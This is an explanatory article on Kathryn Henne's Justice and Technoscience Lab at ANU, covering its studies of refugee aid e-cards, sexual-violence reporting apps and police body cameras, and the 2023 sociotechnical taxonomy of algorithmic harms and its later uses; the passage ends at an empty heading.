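# Kathryn Henne and the Justice and Technoscience Lab: research on technology, inequality and regulation

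## The lab and its approach since 2019

The Justice and Technoscience Lab, or JusTech, is a research group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its members study how new technologies affect inequality, and how governments and others might regulate those technologies better. Kathryn (Kate) Henne, a professor with a doctorate in criminology, leads the lab and directs its parent school, the School of Regulation and Global Governance (RegNet). JusTech is distinct from Just Tech, a programme of the Social Science Research Council in the United States.

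The lab dates from 2019. Henne's account of its origin is brief: some students were worried about the "unintended consequences and harms" of emerging technologies, and the lab was a way to support them. She gave this account to Benjamin Hosking, who profiled her for ANU's AI website. She added that the group is "agnostic to the individual technology". Hosking lists four areas of work:

- artificial intelligence
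- climate finance, the money that governments and investors put into cutting emissions or adapting to a warmer climate
- digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which many services run
- neurotechnologies, devices that record or alter the activity of the brain and nerves

These technologies have little in common technically, but the researchers ask similar questions about them. Henne's team looks for effects that policymakers failed to anticipate, and ANU describes the lab's subject as the way "power asymmetries affect technoscience in practice". One example of a power asymmetry is an agency being able to cut off a family's payments based on a database that the family can neither see nor correct.

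According to ANU, the lab also aims to produce knowledge that others can use to counteract the harmful effects of innovation and bring about fairer outcomes. Its publications can therefore be expected to argue for changes as well as report findings. The lab's breadth can help researchers who move between AI and brain devices spot problems that recur in both, but it probably also means they seldom know either technology as well as a specialist does.

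### RegNet and the broad meaning of regulation

The criminologist John Braithwaite and the psychologist Valerie Braithwaite founded RegNet more than 25 years ago. It began as the Regulatory Institutions Network and kept the abbreviation when it became a school, according to its 2026 annual report. John Braithwaite is associated with responsive regulation, the idea that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate to sanctions if persuasion fails.

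RegNet defines regulation much more broadly than law. In its 2021 annual report, it counts the design of the internet, the operation of markets and everyday norms as regulation, as well as walls and stairs, which steer how people move. On this view, regulators include private organisations, religious institutions and customary leaders as well as government agencies. The definition matters for research on technology because a researcher who looked only at legislation would miss some of the people who regulate. If a welfare office accepts claims only through a smartphone app, for example, the app's designers are regulating claimants, whether or not any statute mentions smartphones.

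The school also teaches working regulators. It offers a master's degree in technology governance and runs a professional course, The Professional Regulator, with a national network of regulators and the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. Henne has taught on that course and on two others about governing new technologies. This teaching gives her direct contact with officials, which is useful for a group that wants its findings to change practice.

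### Henne's route to the subject

Henne received her doctorate in criminology, law and society from the University of California, Irvine, in 2011. ANU's research portal also lists graduate certificates she earned there the same year in feminist studies, in critical theory and in the anthropology of medicine, science and technology. Her later work reflects each of these fields. Criminologists like Henne ask how institutions come to treat some people as dangerous or undeserving. Feminist scholars have long asked whose experience counts as evidence, and anthropologists of science study laboratories and clinics by watching what people do there.

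She then held a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded research professorship, at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, and by 2021 she had become RegNet's director. Her profile at The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics, also lists her as a chief investigator on Humanising Machine Intelligence, an ANU research project.

Henne traces part of her interest to her childhood. She grew up in a small, comparatively poor and ethnically mixed town in Pennsylvania, about five hundred metres from one of the largest landfills in the United States. She told Hosking that government seldom intervened against damaging industry practices there, and that she saw the effects differ between racial groups. Large solar and data-centre developments have since come to the surrounding area, and she has gone back to study how residents understand them.

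Much of her research concerns sport, health and brain injury. In *Violent Impacts* (2025), a book about concussion, she and Matt Ventresca point out that public discussion focuses mostly on athletes, who are a small proportion of the people with brain injuries, and often leaves out victims of domestic violence. The technology research centers on the same problem of whose injuries institutions notice.

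### Four terms

The journal Internet Policy Review, on its author page *Kathryn Henne*, describes her field as the intersection of technoscience, intersecting inequalities and regulation. The terms sociotechnical and datafication also help explain the lab's studies.

*Technoscience* means science and technology treated as one activity, shaped by the institutions and interests that carry it out. One example is a sensor in a football helmet that measures blows to the head. Scientists need the sensor to collect data, the manufacturer needs their results to sell it, and a league that pays for both the sensor and the research has some influence over which blows count as serious. It would be hard to explain either the science or the product without studying them together.

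A problem is *sociotechnical* when a technical system and its social setting produce it together. Suppose a welfare agency's software flags people whose income varies from week to week. It often flags casual workers, who can't reach anyone to explain because the agency has cut its telephone staff. Better software would reduce the number of wrong flags, but people who were still wrongly flagged would have nobody to call, so changing the technology alone wouldn't fix the problem.

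*Datafication* means turning people's conduct or experiences into data that others can store, compare and use. A school does this when it gives each pupil a daily behaviour score. The score can follow a child to another school, where staff may act on it before meeting the child, whereas a teacher's impression stays mostly with that teacher.

*Intersecting inequalities* are disadvantages, such as those of race, gender, class and disability, that combine and can't be understood separately. A company might hire Black men for its factory and white women for its offices, but never hire a Black woman. Its figures for race and for sex would each look acceptable, and the exclusion would appear only when someone looked at both together. Engineers can miss a similar problem when they test an algorithm's error rates for women and for Black people but never for Black women.

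### From fieldwork to advice

The lab has no single published protocol, but Henne's descriptions and her colleagues' studies suggest a fairly regular order of work.

The lab's approach starts with the people a technology affects. Hosking refers to empirical studies of lived experience, which usually means interviews and ethnography (the long observation of people in their own surroundings). Jenna Imad Harb, a sociologist and member of the lab, wrote her ANU doctorate on the everyday repair work behind humanitarian aid in Lebanon. RegNet reports that at a conference on AI, law and society in Sydney in February 2025, she described the different kinds of labour needed to cope with breakdowns in digital aid systems, and how data workers resisted systems they saw as unreasonable. Inspecting the software alone would not have revealed that labour. The lab's early work on the pandemic also took the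 viewpoint of people living under the rules. In 2021, according to RegNet, its members reported on how people had adapted as regulations kept changing.

The researchers then ask who gains power from the arrangement and who loses it. Harb and Henne, for example, argued on Power to Persuade, an Australian social policy blog, that the pandemic had exposed the dangers of trusting private entities with public data. A company that takes on a public task in an emergency may end up holding information about citizens who had little choice about providing it. Harb and Henne called for carefully designed regulation. The researchers also consider intersecting inequalities at this stage, since the loss of control rarely falls on everyone equally.

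Henne calls the next step translation. Her team combines existing research on bias and discrimination in algorithms with its own fieldwork, then rewrites the result for policymakers and engineers with no background in social science, so they can improve a design. The team also tries to involve civil society groups. The best-known product of this work is a 2023 taxonomy of algorithmic harms, which Henne helped to develop.

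Henne says she works in this order partly for ethical reasons. She told Hosking that researchers who produce knowledge about these technologies should share it and value what the people living with the effects already know. There is also a practical case for it, since a claimant whose payment has stopped can often describe a failure that the system has recorded as a success.

The lab's fieldwork can show in detail how a harm comes about and what it does to someone, but it is a poor way to learn how common the harm is. It may also give a skewed picture, because researchers who begin with people a system has hurt will meet fewer of those it has helped. A government deciding whether to keep the system would need other evidence too. Turning findings into a list short enough for an engineer to use also means leaving out much of the local detail that made the original findings convincing.

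ANU credits Henne with prizes from two computing conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on human-computer interaction. The prizes are some evidence that the work reaches computing researchers, but weaker evidence that it reaches officials or the engineers who build products.

### Members and collaborators

Harb has the best-documented tie to the lab after Henne. The Conversation introduced her as a member when she was a doctoral student, and ANU still lists her as one now that she is a research fellow at RegNet. She has done fieldwork in the Middle East and the United States and has worked with aid practitioners on their use of biometric technology, which identifies people by features such as fingerprints. Oxford University Press is to publish *Digital Welfare States*, a book by her and Henne on how technology is changing social protection.

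Renee Shelby has a looser connection to the lab. She is a sociologist of science and technology who studies how surveillance and information systems shape racial and gender inequality. The Conversation describes her as a visiting fellow with the lab at a time when she held a postdoctoral post at Northwestern University in the United States. She has since moved to Google, and RegNet's 2025 annual report lists her, with that affiliation, among the international visitors to the school as a whole. Google is one of the companies whose products this field examines, so her job there may help the findings reach engineers, but it is also a reason to note her employer when reading her later work.

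RegNet lists one other member, Marie-Eve Loiselle of Macquarie Law School in Sydney, who chaired the session at which Harb spoke in 2025. ANU says the lab also has partnerships with scholars elsewhere in Australia and overseas. The University of Western Australia's Tech & Policy Lab, for example, lists JusTech as an associated group.

It is less clear whether the current doctoral researchers belong to the lab. Henne is the primary supervisor of Sandra Elhelw, Suvradip Maitra, Maegan Miccelli and Esther McVicar, and an associate supervisor of eight others, but ANU's list of her students does not assign any of them to the lab. Not all of them study digital technology. Miccelli studies how governments came to treat extreme heat as an emergency, and what this means for the people whom emergency services deal with, according to RegNet's announcement of her final doctoral seminar, *Institutionalizing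 emergency management and its implications for extreme heat governance* (2026). Her concern with institutions and vulnerable people is close to the lab's, but it would be a guess to call her thesis a lab project. The same is true of Walter Johnson's recent RegNet doctorate on the emergence of global neurotechnology governance, even though neurotechnology is one of the lab's four areas.

RegNet's 2025 annual report lists research grants under named individuals and none under the lab. It contains no budget for the lab and no full list of its members or publications, and these do not seem to be public elsewhere either. An outsider therefore can't tell how large the lab is, who funds it, or how it divides its effort between AI and the other three areas. It is also not always clear whether a paper by Henne, Harb or Shelby belongs to the lab, to another project or to an employer. A paper can safely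 be attributed to the lab if an author's biography or a university page makes the connection, but otherwise it is better credited to the people who wrote it.

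## Studies of surveillance and data collection: aid, reporting apps and police cameras, 2019 to 2024

In the lab's first years, Henne, Harb and various co-authors studied technologies promoted as help or protection: payment cards for refugees, apps for reporting sexual violence, and police body cameras. These technologies also produce records about people who often have little say in how others use those records.

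### Cash aid in Lebanon

Lebanon has more refugees relative to its population than any other country, many of them from Syria. Cash and vouchers made up about a third of the humanitarian response there in 2024, or $358.7 million, according to Mercy Corps' *A Running Spring or a Dry River* (2025). The worldwide share was 17.8%. Cash lets families decide whether they most need food, rent or medicine. Agencies can pay it onto e-cards, which work much like bank cards, through a shared system called LOUISE (the Lebanon One Unified Inter-Organizational System for E-Cards).

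To get this help, a family has to hand over a lot of information. An agency must first identify each person, and may use an iris scan to do so. It also collects details about the household for an automated assessment of who is poor enough to qualify. Once the family has a card, its transactions can leave records of where it spends its money. A family that only wanted help with the rent may by then have given this information to several organisations.

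In 2014 the Lebanese government asked for access to the biometric database of UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, and claimed that any country owns the data collected on its territory. According to the Middle East Institute, Syrian refugees feared that their details would reach the Syrian government, and some said they planned to refuse iris scans even if that meant losing food and cash aid. The request alone doesn't show that anyone passed data to Syria. Still, consent can mean little in this setting, since a family that depends on the aid can hardly refuse the scan.

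Harb and Henne studied this kind of monitoring with Shelley Bielefeld, a legal scholar. Their *Financialisation and Welfare Surveillance* (2021) compared LOUISE with the Cashless Debit Card, which Australia used to restrict how some welfare recipients spent their payments. The card blocked spending on alcohol and gambling and limited cash withdrawals. Many of the Australians on the card were Indigenous, and many of the people in LOUISE were Syrian refugees.

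*Financialisation* here means running social assistance through financial products and according to financial ideas. An agency that once handed out food now manages card accounts, and it may come to see a poor household as a customer who needs to budget better. Bielefeld and colleagues find it contradictory that promoters of the cards promise empowerment and individual responsibility while recipients have to accept intensive surveillance. They argue that in both countries the technology is part of an attempt to make poor people behave as self-reliant market participants, although the results differ.

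The Australian card, since abolished, took away choices that recipients had when they were paid in ordinary money. But cash on an e-card gives refugees more choice than a food parcel would, and many might reasonably accept some monitoring in return. The comparison therefore shows how surveillance enters very different welfare systems better than it shows whether recipients are worse off overall.

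Harb's doctoral research examined what happens when aid systems fail. According to the ANU School of Regulation and Global Governance, her two cases were the e-cards and the emergency response to the Beirut port explosion. She interviewed people and took part in their daily activities across the Middle East, Europe and North America. Critics had already identified many faults in humanitarian aid, so she asked how people on the ground still keep it going.

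Harb uses the term *repair work*, which she takes from the scholar Steven Jackson, for the small, everyday labour that keeps a fragile system functioning. In *Repair work, resistance and the invisible data labour* (2025), she describes how the digital cash programme for Syrian refugees produced technical breakdowns, gaps in data and very strict rules, and how aid staff, refugees and other residents had to deal with the consequences. For example, if a scanner fails to recognise an elderly woman's iris, a neighbour might take her to another office, where a caseworker might spend the afternoon getting her record corrected. The agency's figures would then include the successful payment but not the hours of work it required.

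Harb compares this labour with housework and care, which are also often unpaid or undervalued and have historically fallen to people with little power. Repair also gave data workers the means for the resistance she described in Sydney. If she is right that the system depends on this labour, an agency that cuts its local staff after digitising its payments may remove the people who make the payments work. An evaluation that counts only completed payments would attribute their work to the software.

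Her research can't show whether a paper system would have needed less repair, and older forms of aid broke down too. Açıkyıldız, who has also studied biometrics in Lebanon, notes that agencies credit the technology with preventing fraud and speeding up delivery, while critics warn about privacy and wrongful exclusion, but that there has been little field research on its effects.

Henne and Harb's *Digital Welfare States*, still forthcoming in mid-2026, extends this work from particular cards and aid programmes to social protection generally. Harb continues to publish on humanitarian aid and, according to ANU, has contributed to a blog series on digital welfare run by the research institute Data & Society.

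### Apps for reporting sexual violence

Henne, Harb and Renee Shelby studied reporting apps, whose central purpose is to help people document sexual violence or harassment and perhaps report it. Refugees give an agency data to receive money, whereas the record is itself the service these apps provide. Some also offer emergency help or education. Two examples of reporting apps are Callisto, a system for survivors of sexual assault at American universities, and Spot, a chatbot for reporting misconduct at work.

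Jess Ladd founded the non-profit Callisto in 2011, and universities at first hosted it for their students. Since October 2023, anyone with an American university email address has been able to use a new version, Callisto Vault. The management scholars Arrieta and Crivellini Eger describe how it works in a favourable 2026 article.

A survivor begins with an incident log, a form modelled on the ones that police and university disciplinary bodies use. She can skip any question. The entry is timestamped, and encryption prevents even Callisto's engineers from reading it. She can also enter an identifier for the assailant, such as a social media handle, into a matching system. If another survivor enters the same identifier, the system alerts a legal options counsellor, who contacts each of them separately and explains their options. They meet, or report together, only if both agree.

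Callisto aims to spare survivors the risk of being the first to come forward. It relies heavily on the counsellor, who gives legal advice and also checks that each report is genuine, because assailants often enter their own handles, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them. In 2019 Callisto's technology chief, Rajan, said that only the counsellor could read what users had submitted, and only after a match. Callisto also structured users' conversations with the counsellor to be legally privileged, so a court could not normally force the counsellor to disclose them.

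In a conversation with Spot, the user answers questions about what happened, and the software compiles the answers into a dated report that the user can keep or send to an employer.

Both tools turn an experience that someone may remember out of order, or with gaps, into the kind of document institutions are used to handling. This can help, because a record from the week of an assault may carry more weight than a memory two years later. But whoever designs the questions decides in advance which facts matter. For example, a hotel cleaner might use such a tool to report a supervisor who harasses her and also controls her work visa. She could enter the date, the place and the supervisor's name, but the form might have no field for the visa, which is the reason she can't risk a complaint.

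In *The Datafication of #MeToo* (2021), Henne, Shelby and Harb analysed how two reporting apps shape accounts of violence in this way, and who benefits from the data. They use the idea of *racial capitalism*, associated with the political theorist Cedric Robinson, that capitalism has developed by exploiting racial inequality, so race affects whose labour, land or, in this case, information others can profit from. Their argument has three parts.

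- **Ownership.** An app extracts information from survivors and turns it into something that an organisation can own or control. The survivor supplies the experience, but someone else sets the terms on which it becomes data.
- **Accumulation of capital.** Control over the data brings further benefits to those who already have it. A larger collection of reports might help a provider attract funders or customers, for example, without any of the gain returning to survivors.
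- **The selling of diversity.** Diversity and inclusion become products. An employer could buy a reporting tool and advertise it as proof of an inclusive workplace, while the managers who ignored earlier complaints stay in their jobs.

Henne and colleagues add that these patterns are common on digital platforms, which also tend to depend on complex financial partnerships and often have troubled relationships with the criminal legal system. Those relationships matter for survivors who have good reason to avoid the police, because a record that suits a police investigation may be of little use to them.

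The argument fits some apps better than others. Accumulation is easier to see in a company that sells software to employers than in a non-profit. It is also harder to say that an organisation owns data it can't read, although Callisto could still gain funding or influence from the number of people who trust it with their accounts. Callisto has also moved away from universities. The New York Health Foundation, one of its funders, reported that a product planned for 2020 would connect survivors with an attorney instead of a campus official, and since 2023 survivors haven't needed their university to adopt the system. However, Callisto's reasons for leaving the universities partly support the critique. Its chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, told Arrieta and Crivellini Eger that "schools are part of the problem", and they write that universities had put their reputations ahead of survivors.

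A companion article applies a similar critique to data protection, the rules and practices that govern how organisations handle personal information. Lawyers often treat this as a matter between an individual and whoever holds her data, asking whether she consented and whether the data is secure. Theilen, Baur and colleagues point out in *Feminist data protection*, their introduction to the collection in which the article appeared, that some early German thinking was broader. A 1972 report for the country's interior ministry described data protection as a response to the unequal power of those who process data and those whom the data describe, and as especially important for minorities.

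Shelby, Harb and Henne (2021) take this wider view in *Whiteness in and through data protection*, which surveys apps and chatbots. By whiteness they mean a social norm that treats white people's circumstances as the default. They trace it through political, representational and structural dimensions, terms from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersecting inequalities. The political dimension concerns whose demands shape the response to violence, as when a campaign assumes that survivors want more policing. The representational dimension concerns whom people picture as a typical survivor. The structural dimension covers the institutions and conditions that survivors face, which may expose one woman to deportation but not another.

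The companion article mainly adds that an app can be equally secure for all its users and still protect some of them less than others. Two women might use the same app with the same encryption and terms, but if one has no legal right to live in the country, a report to the police could have far worse consequences for her. Shelby and colleagues still don't dismiss the apps, which they argue confront some forms of oppression and help to produce others.

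Both articles are mainly about design and the arrangements around it, so neither can establish how the apps affected their users. Such research can identify what a form records, who receives the answers and who gains financially, but not whether Black survivors had worse outcomes than white survivors, or whether either group would have been better off without the app. Henry, Witt and Vasil (2024), in *A 'design justice' approach to developing digital tools for addressing gender-based violence*, list possible benefits that a critic of the design could easily miss, including greater certainty about what to do and safer behaviour.

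Callisto says that early users were six times more likely to report an assault and three times more likely to seek support. But students who look for a reporting tool are probably already more inclined to report, so the app may explain only part of the difference. Researchers could test its effect better by comparing similar universities before and after some of them adopted it, separating the results by race, and asking survivors who stopped using the app why they stopped.

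### What counts as evidence about police cameras

Researchers have tested police body-worn cameras far more than the apps, and the dispute is about whether they have measured the right things. Police forces in the United States and Canada adopted the cameras quickly after publicised violence against people of colour, and often said the cameras would make officers more accountable. Henne and Harb reviewed the research on the cameras with Krystle Shore, then a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo. Henne told ANU Reporter in 2021 that the evidence on their effectiveness was mixed.

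Henne, Shore and Harb go further in *Body-worn cameras, police violence and the politics of evidence* and criticise how that evidence was produced. They used ideas from critical race theory and the social study of science to analyse the evaluations as texts, asking how the researchers defined the problem. They found that the field gives special weight to randomised controlled trials, and that its studies mostly treat police violence as something that happens in encounters between an officer and a member of the public.

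Henne and colleagues warn that favourable studies of police cameras can direct attention away from the institutions and conditions that sustain police violence. They describe this narrowing as *ontological gerrymandering*, a phrase from the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch for drawing the line between what is open to question and what everyone takes for granted in a place that suits the argument. For example, if officers wearing cameras stopped the same Black teenagers on one street forty times a month, politely and without force, a trial that counts complaints and uses of force would record forty good encounters, even though the teenagers object to being stopped forty times.

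Researchers have good reason to value these randomised trials, however, because chance determines who has a camera and when. The groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their results probably comes from the cameras. Reading documents and interviewing residents can't isolate an effect in this way. A trial can therefore give a trustworthy answer to a limited question. The critique applies most strongly to people who treat that answer as a verdict on police accountability in general, and less to the trials themselves. If cameras don't reliably reduce force even in individual encounters, Henne's case for looking beyond them is stronger.

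Henne wants governments to consider non-police response teams and more money for housing, mental health and after-school programmes. She also cites Amanda Porter's research on Indigenous community patrols in New South Wales, which can prevent contact between young people and the police. These may be better investments than cameras, but a review of camera studies can't show this. Someone would have to test them and agree with the communities involved on what would count as success.

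Police cameras raise a different difficulty in domestic violence cases, because the person on film may be the victim. In November 2024 Henne, Gretton and Samuels-Wortley cited a major Australian study from earlier that year, which acknowledged that footage could be useful in these cases but found that it might not support victim-survivors because of more basic problems with how police deal with them. For example, officers who arrive after an attack may mistake a frightened woman for the aggressor, and filming her distress would not correct their mistake.

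That 2024 article was mainly about what police might do with their footage next. About 95% of it is never viewed. Companies such as Axon, Polis Solutions and Truleo sell AI tools to analyse police data, and Truleo says its software can improve officers' professionalism. Henne, Gretton (who works on AI at ANU) and Samuels-Wortley (a criminologist) question whether what the software measures as professionalism corresponds to officers' core duties; for example, an officer could speak courteously throughout an unjustified stop.

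Seattle's trial of Truleo suggests that police may also resist the tools. The city's police department called the trial "promising" but ended the contract after a case of unprofessional conduct, in which the police union argued that the use of footage had infringed the officer's privacy. The cancellation is therefore little evidence of how accurate the software was, but it suggests that an officer can see workplace surveillance in the same footage that the public sees as accountability.

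Truleo told The Conversation that police in Australia were using its technology, but did not say which force. Every Australian force the site asked denied using or considering it, except the Queensland Police Service, which neither confirmed nor ruled it out. The service said it was trialling AI with "a variety of technology" in its work on domestic and family violence, and would evaluate the trial before deciding what to do next.

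Henne and colleagues set three conditions for such tools to be valuable. Police should first evaluate the tools thoroughly where they will use them, since software trained on foreign speech may misread Australian accents and insults. Police and companies should also disclose how they use footage, including where and under what arrangements they process and store it. Third, and most important in their view, AI must not replace organisational and structural reform.

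As an example of what can go wrong without such reform, they cite a programme New South Wales Police began in 2000 that used data analysis to predict who might commit crimes. The state's police watchdog found that it disproportionately targeted Indigenous young people, who then faced closer surveillance and more arrests for minor offences. The police ended it in 2023. A Queensland proposal to predict domestic violence with AI carries a similar risk. Experts have warned that it could lead police to treat victim-survivors as criminals.

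A police force could check the first two conditions before signing a contract, by testing the software on local recordings and publishing its terms for storing data. The third is much harder to apply because the authors don't say how much reform would be enough or who should judge it. A force that wanted the software could cite almost any new training course as evidence that it had met the condition.

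## The 2023 taxonomy of algorithmic harms and its later use

The studies of aid cards, reporting apps and police cameras each examined one kind of technology in detail. A team at a software company, however, usually needs to anticipate many possible harms, for example from a ranking system that millions of people will use for different purposes. Henne, Shelby and nine co-authors wrote their taxonomy of algorithmic harms to help such teams. It first appeared as a preprint by Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, and the 2023 version is titled *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They define an algorithmic harm as an adverse experience that results from a system's deployment and operation in the world.

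Nine of the eleven authors gave Google as an affiliation. Shelby listed both Google Research and JusTech, which ties the lab to the taxonomy, but the work is only partly the lab's. Google's interests had no obvious influence on the list of harms, which includes exploited labour and the environmental harm caused by computing, both awkward subjects for the company.

### How the authors built the list

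Shelby and colleagues carried out a scoping review, a survey of what researchers have written on a broad subject and the terms they use. They searched a database of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm", which returned 118 results, or 85 papers after removing duplicates. They found 125 more sources by following citations and searching the publications of non-governmental and professional organisations. They excluded 38 sources that were off the subject or unavailable in full, which left 172. They stopped collecting in July 2022.

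Two researchers independently recorded how each source described harm. The team then coded the descriptions by theme, labelling each one, merging labels that meant the same thing and grouping related ones. For example, they merged "physical harm" with "physical injury", and grouped online stalking with the sharing of explicit images without consent. They repeated the grouping three times. They kept the number of main categories small because they had in mind users who knew little about the subject.

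Between April and September 2022, four of the authors went through the draft taxonomy with product managers, software engineers, policy researchers, ethicists and social scientists. They recruited these people through their own networks and chose them for their role in anticipating harm. The lab usually starts instead with the people a technology affects. The taxonomy drew those people's views mainly from published research, although the authors prioritised harms that marginalised communities had described themselves.

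A scoping review can establish which harms researchers have written about and where they agree on terms, but not how often a harm occurs, how serious it is or what causes it. A harm may appear in many papers because it is easy to study, or in none because no researcher interviewed the people it affected. The grouping also depends on judgement, so another team could reasonably sort the same 172 sources differently.

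Researchers already agreed fairly well on three of the five main categories: representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. The authors assembled the other two, interpersonal and societal harms, from more scattered material. Their first round of coding produced 66 labels for interpersonal harms and 68 for societal harms, but only 10 to 14 for each of the others, so the interpersonal and societal categories cover much more varied problems.

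### Five categories and twenty sub-types

| Category | What goes wrong | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups | Stereotyping groups; demeaning them; erasing them; alienating them; denying people the opportunity to self-identify; reifying essentialist social categories |
| Allocative | A system distributes resources or opportunities inequitably | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
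| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; increased labour; service or benefit loss |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people or communities, or a person's sense of control | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
| Societal | Systems damage institutions, culture, the economy or the environment on a large scale | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; macro socio-economic harms; environmental harms |

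The six representational sub-types come from an earlier taxonomy by Katzman and colleagues, who studied software that labels images. In one example of demeaning a group, Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that online searches for names associated with Black people produced a higher share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. To *reify an essentialist category* is to treat a social category as fixed and natural, as software does when it infers a person's gender from the shape of their face.

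Alienation appears twice in the taxonomy, with different meanings. As a representational harm, it occurs when a system ignores the relevance of someone's group membership, for instance by describing a photograph of a civil rights march as people walking. As a quality-of-service harm, it is the exclusion someone feels when a product does not work for them. Shelby and colleagues found the representational version described only by Katzman's team, so there is little evidence for including it in the list.

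The interpersonal category includes harms that do not directly involve another person. One woman kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage, which the taxonomy classifies as diminished health and well-being. In a case of technology-facilitated violence, a woman's former partner kept appearing where she was, and she later learned that a second person had connected to her car through its app. Societal harms tend to be indirect and build up over time, so there may be no single incident to report.

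### One fault, several harms: speech recognition

A single technical fault in speech recognition can lead to harms in several categories. Shelby and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koenecke's team that found an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers across five commercial systems. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 200-word answer, these rates would mean about 70 errors for a Black speaker and 38 for a white speaker.

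*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of how users experience such errors, reports that developers had trained these systems mostly on standard American English from disproportionately white speakers. Koenecke's team found that the gap persisted when speakers used identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. The systems were worse at handling Black speakers' pronunciation. For example, they might write "pin" when a speaker who pronounces the two words alike says "pen".

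The first harms concern quality of service. A Black user may face increased labour because she has to repeat herself or imitate another accent. She may also feel alienated, like a participant in earlier research who objected, "I have to change how I speak and who I am". If she gives up on the product, she also loses the service.

The same software can cause an allocative harm when an employer uses it. Suppose a company asks applicants to record a video, transcribes it automatically and ranks the transcripts. The Black applicant's transcript contains more errors, so she ranks lower and loses the chance of an interview, perhaps without learning that the software had transcribed her answers wrongly. Shelby and colleagues also list transcription errors in court among political and civic harms, because such errors can affect how fairly a legal system treats people.

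Working through the categories helps identify who could prevent each harm. Engineers could train the system on more varied speech, the employer could let applicants correct their transcripts, and a court could have a person check the recording. A team that looked only at the word error rate might miss the last two remedies.

The 2020 figures describe old systems, and a recent equivalent is hard to find. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) report mean error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers across systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. The rates were 23% for Chicanx (Mexican American) speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people in Washington State. Google's system made errors on 26% of African American speakers' words and 16% of white speakers' words, while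 IBM's error rate was 21% for both groups.

This doesn't show that the gap has narrowed since 2020. Scott and colleagues tested the systems in 2022 on only four speakers from each group, who read single words inside a fixed sentence. Conversation would probably have produced more errors. Newer models still perform unequally, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), but the evidence it cites on OpenAI's Whisper model mostly concerns regional accents, non-native speakers and children. That evidence therefore can't replace the original comparison between Black and white Americans.

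### The disability review

The most detailed later use of the taxonomy is a review by Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*. The three University of Maryland researchers began with 423 publications and kept 76, published between 2019 and 2023. They identified 175 instances of harm to disabled people, labelled them with Shelby's categories and grouped them into 48 patterns.

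Many of the instances fitted the original list easily. One wheelchair user's laptop had a face-recognition login that recognised their cat, but they had to get down on the floor for it to recognise them. A student with a condition that causes uncontrolled eye movements feared that exam-monitoring software would report the movements as a sign of cheating, which could be an opportunity loss. Wang and colleagues found examples of every sub-type except environmental harm. They suspect that disabled people will also suffer disproportionately from the climate harms of AI, but none of the 76 papers documented this.

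They added three patterns that they consider specific to disability.

- **Inability to verify output.** A blind person may have no way to check what an app reports. If it mistakes a stranger for a friend, the user might hug the stranger.
- **Rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology.** An organisation might replace human interpreters with a cheap sign-language translation service. This could satisfy its legal duty while leaving Deaf people with worse access than before.
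- **Legitimisation of the medical model of disability.** The medical model treats disability as a defect in a person, whereas a social model emphasises the lack of support around them. Software designed to detect or eliminate disability can make the medical model seem like the only one.

The second addition is probably the most useful to a government or employer. The original quality-of-service category covers differences in how well a system works for different groups, but Deaf people in this example are worse off because the system replaced something better, which a test of the software alone would not reveal.

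Wang's team also had trouble keeping the categories separate. They merged increased labour with service or benefit loss because the two often occur together when a product works badly for disabled people. They describe the inability to verify output as a quality-of-service harm in their introduction but place it under interpersonal harms in their results. Shelby and colleagues had warned of grey areas and said that several harms could occur at once. The overlap matters little to a team brainstorming possible problems, but a regulator who counted harms by category could get different totals depending on who sorted them.

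Interpersonal harms were the most common in the review, with 61 instances, while allocative harms made up about a tenth of the total. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these proportions as a measure of how common each harm is in the world, because they chose publications that focus on individual users. Researchers who study individual users can easily record an upsetting recommendation, but they may miss an algorithm's rejection of a disabled applicant because she may never learn of it. About a third of the papers dealt with blind people or people with low vision, and other disabilities, including learning disabilities, received much less attention.

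### Other uses

Other researchers have mostly used the taxonomy to name types of harm. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study in which communities evaluated how image generators represent their cultures, uses the five categories to explain what misrepresentation can lead to. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) gives practitioners labels for the same kinds of harm, such as "#AllocativeHarm". *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) credits Shelby's team with adding the interpersonal and social-system categories to earlier lists.

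*ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms with the help of the people they might affect, adopts the taxonomy and describes it as "prominent and highly cited". It says that naming harms is not enough to prevent them, and connects each harm to the biases that might cause it. These connections could help an engineer who knows that a system might erase a group but not which part of the system to examine.

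*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) offers a more technical refinement, separating a system's behaviour from its effects on people. A chatbot that describes all nurses as women has produced a stereotype, whether or not a reader believes it or feels insulted. An evaluator can check for the stereotype by examining the output, but has to study readers to learn about its effects. Shelby's representational sub-types include both behaviours and effects, so anyone turning them into a test would first have to decide which to measure.

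Organisations that record AI incidents have also developed their own classifications. One example is *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), by Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues. Its co-authors include Charlie Pownall of AIAAIC, which maintains a public repository of such incidents.

None of these works is a formal standard or a rule that companies must follow. They are good evidence that researchers find the categories useful, but weak evidence that the taxonomy has changed any product.

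### Objections and replies

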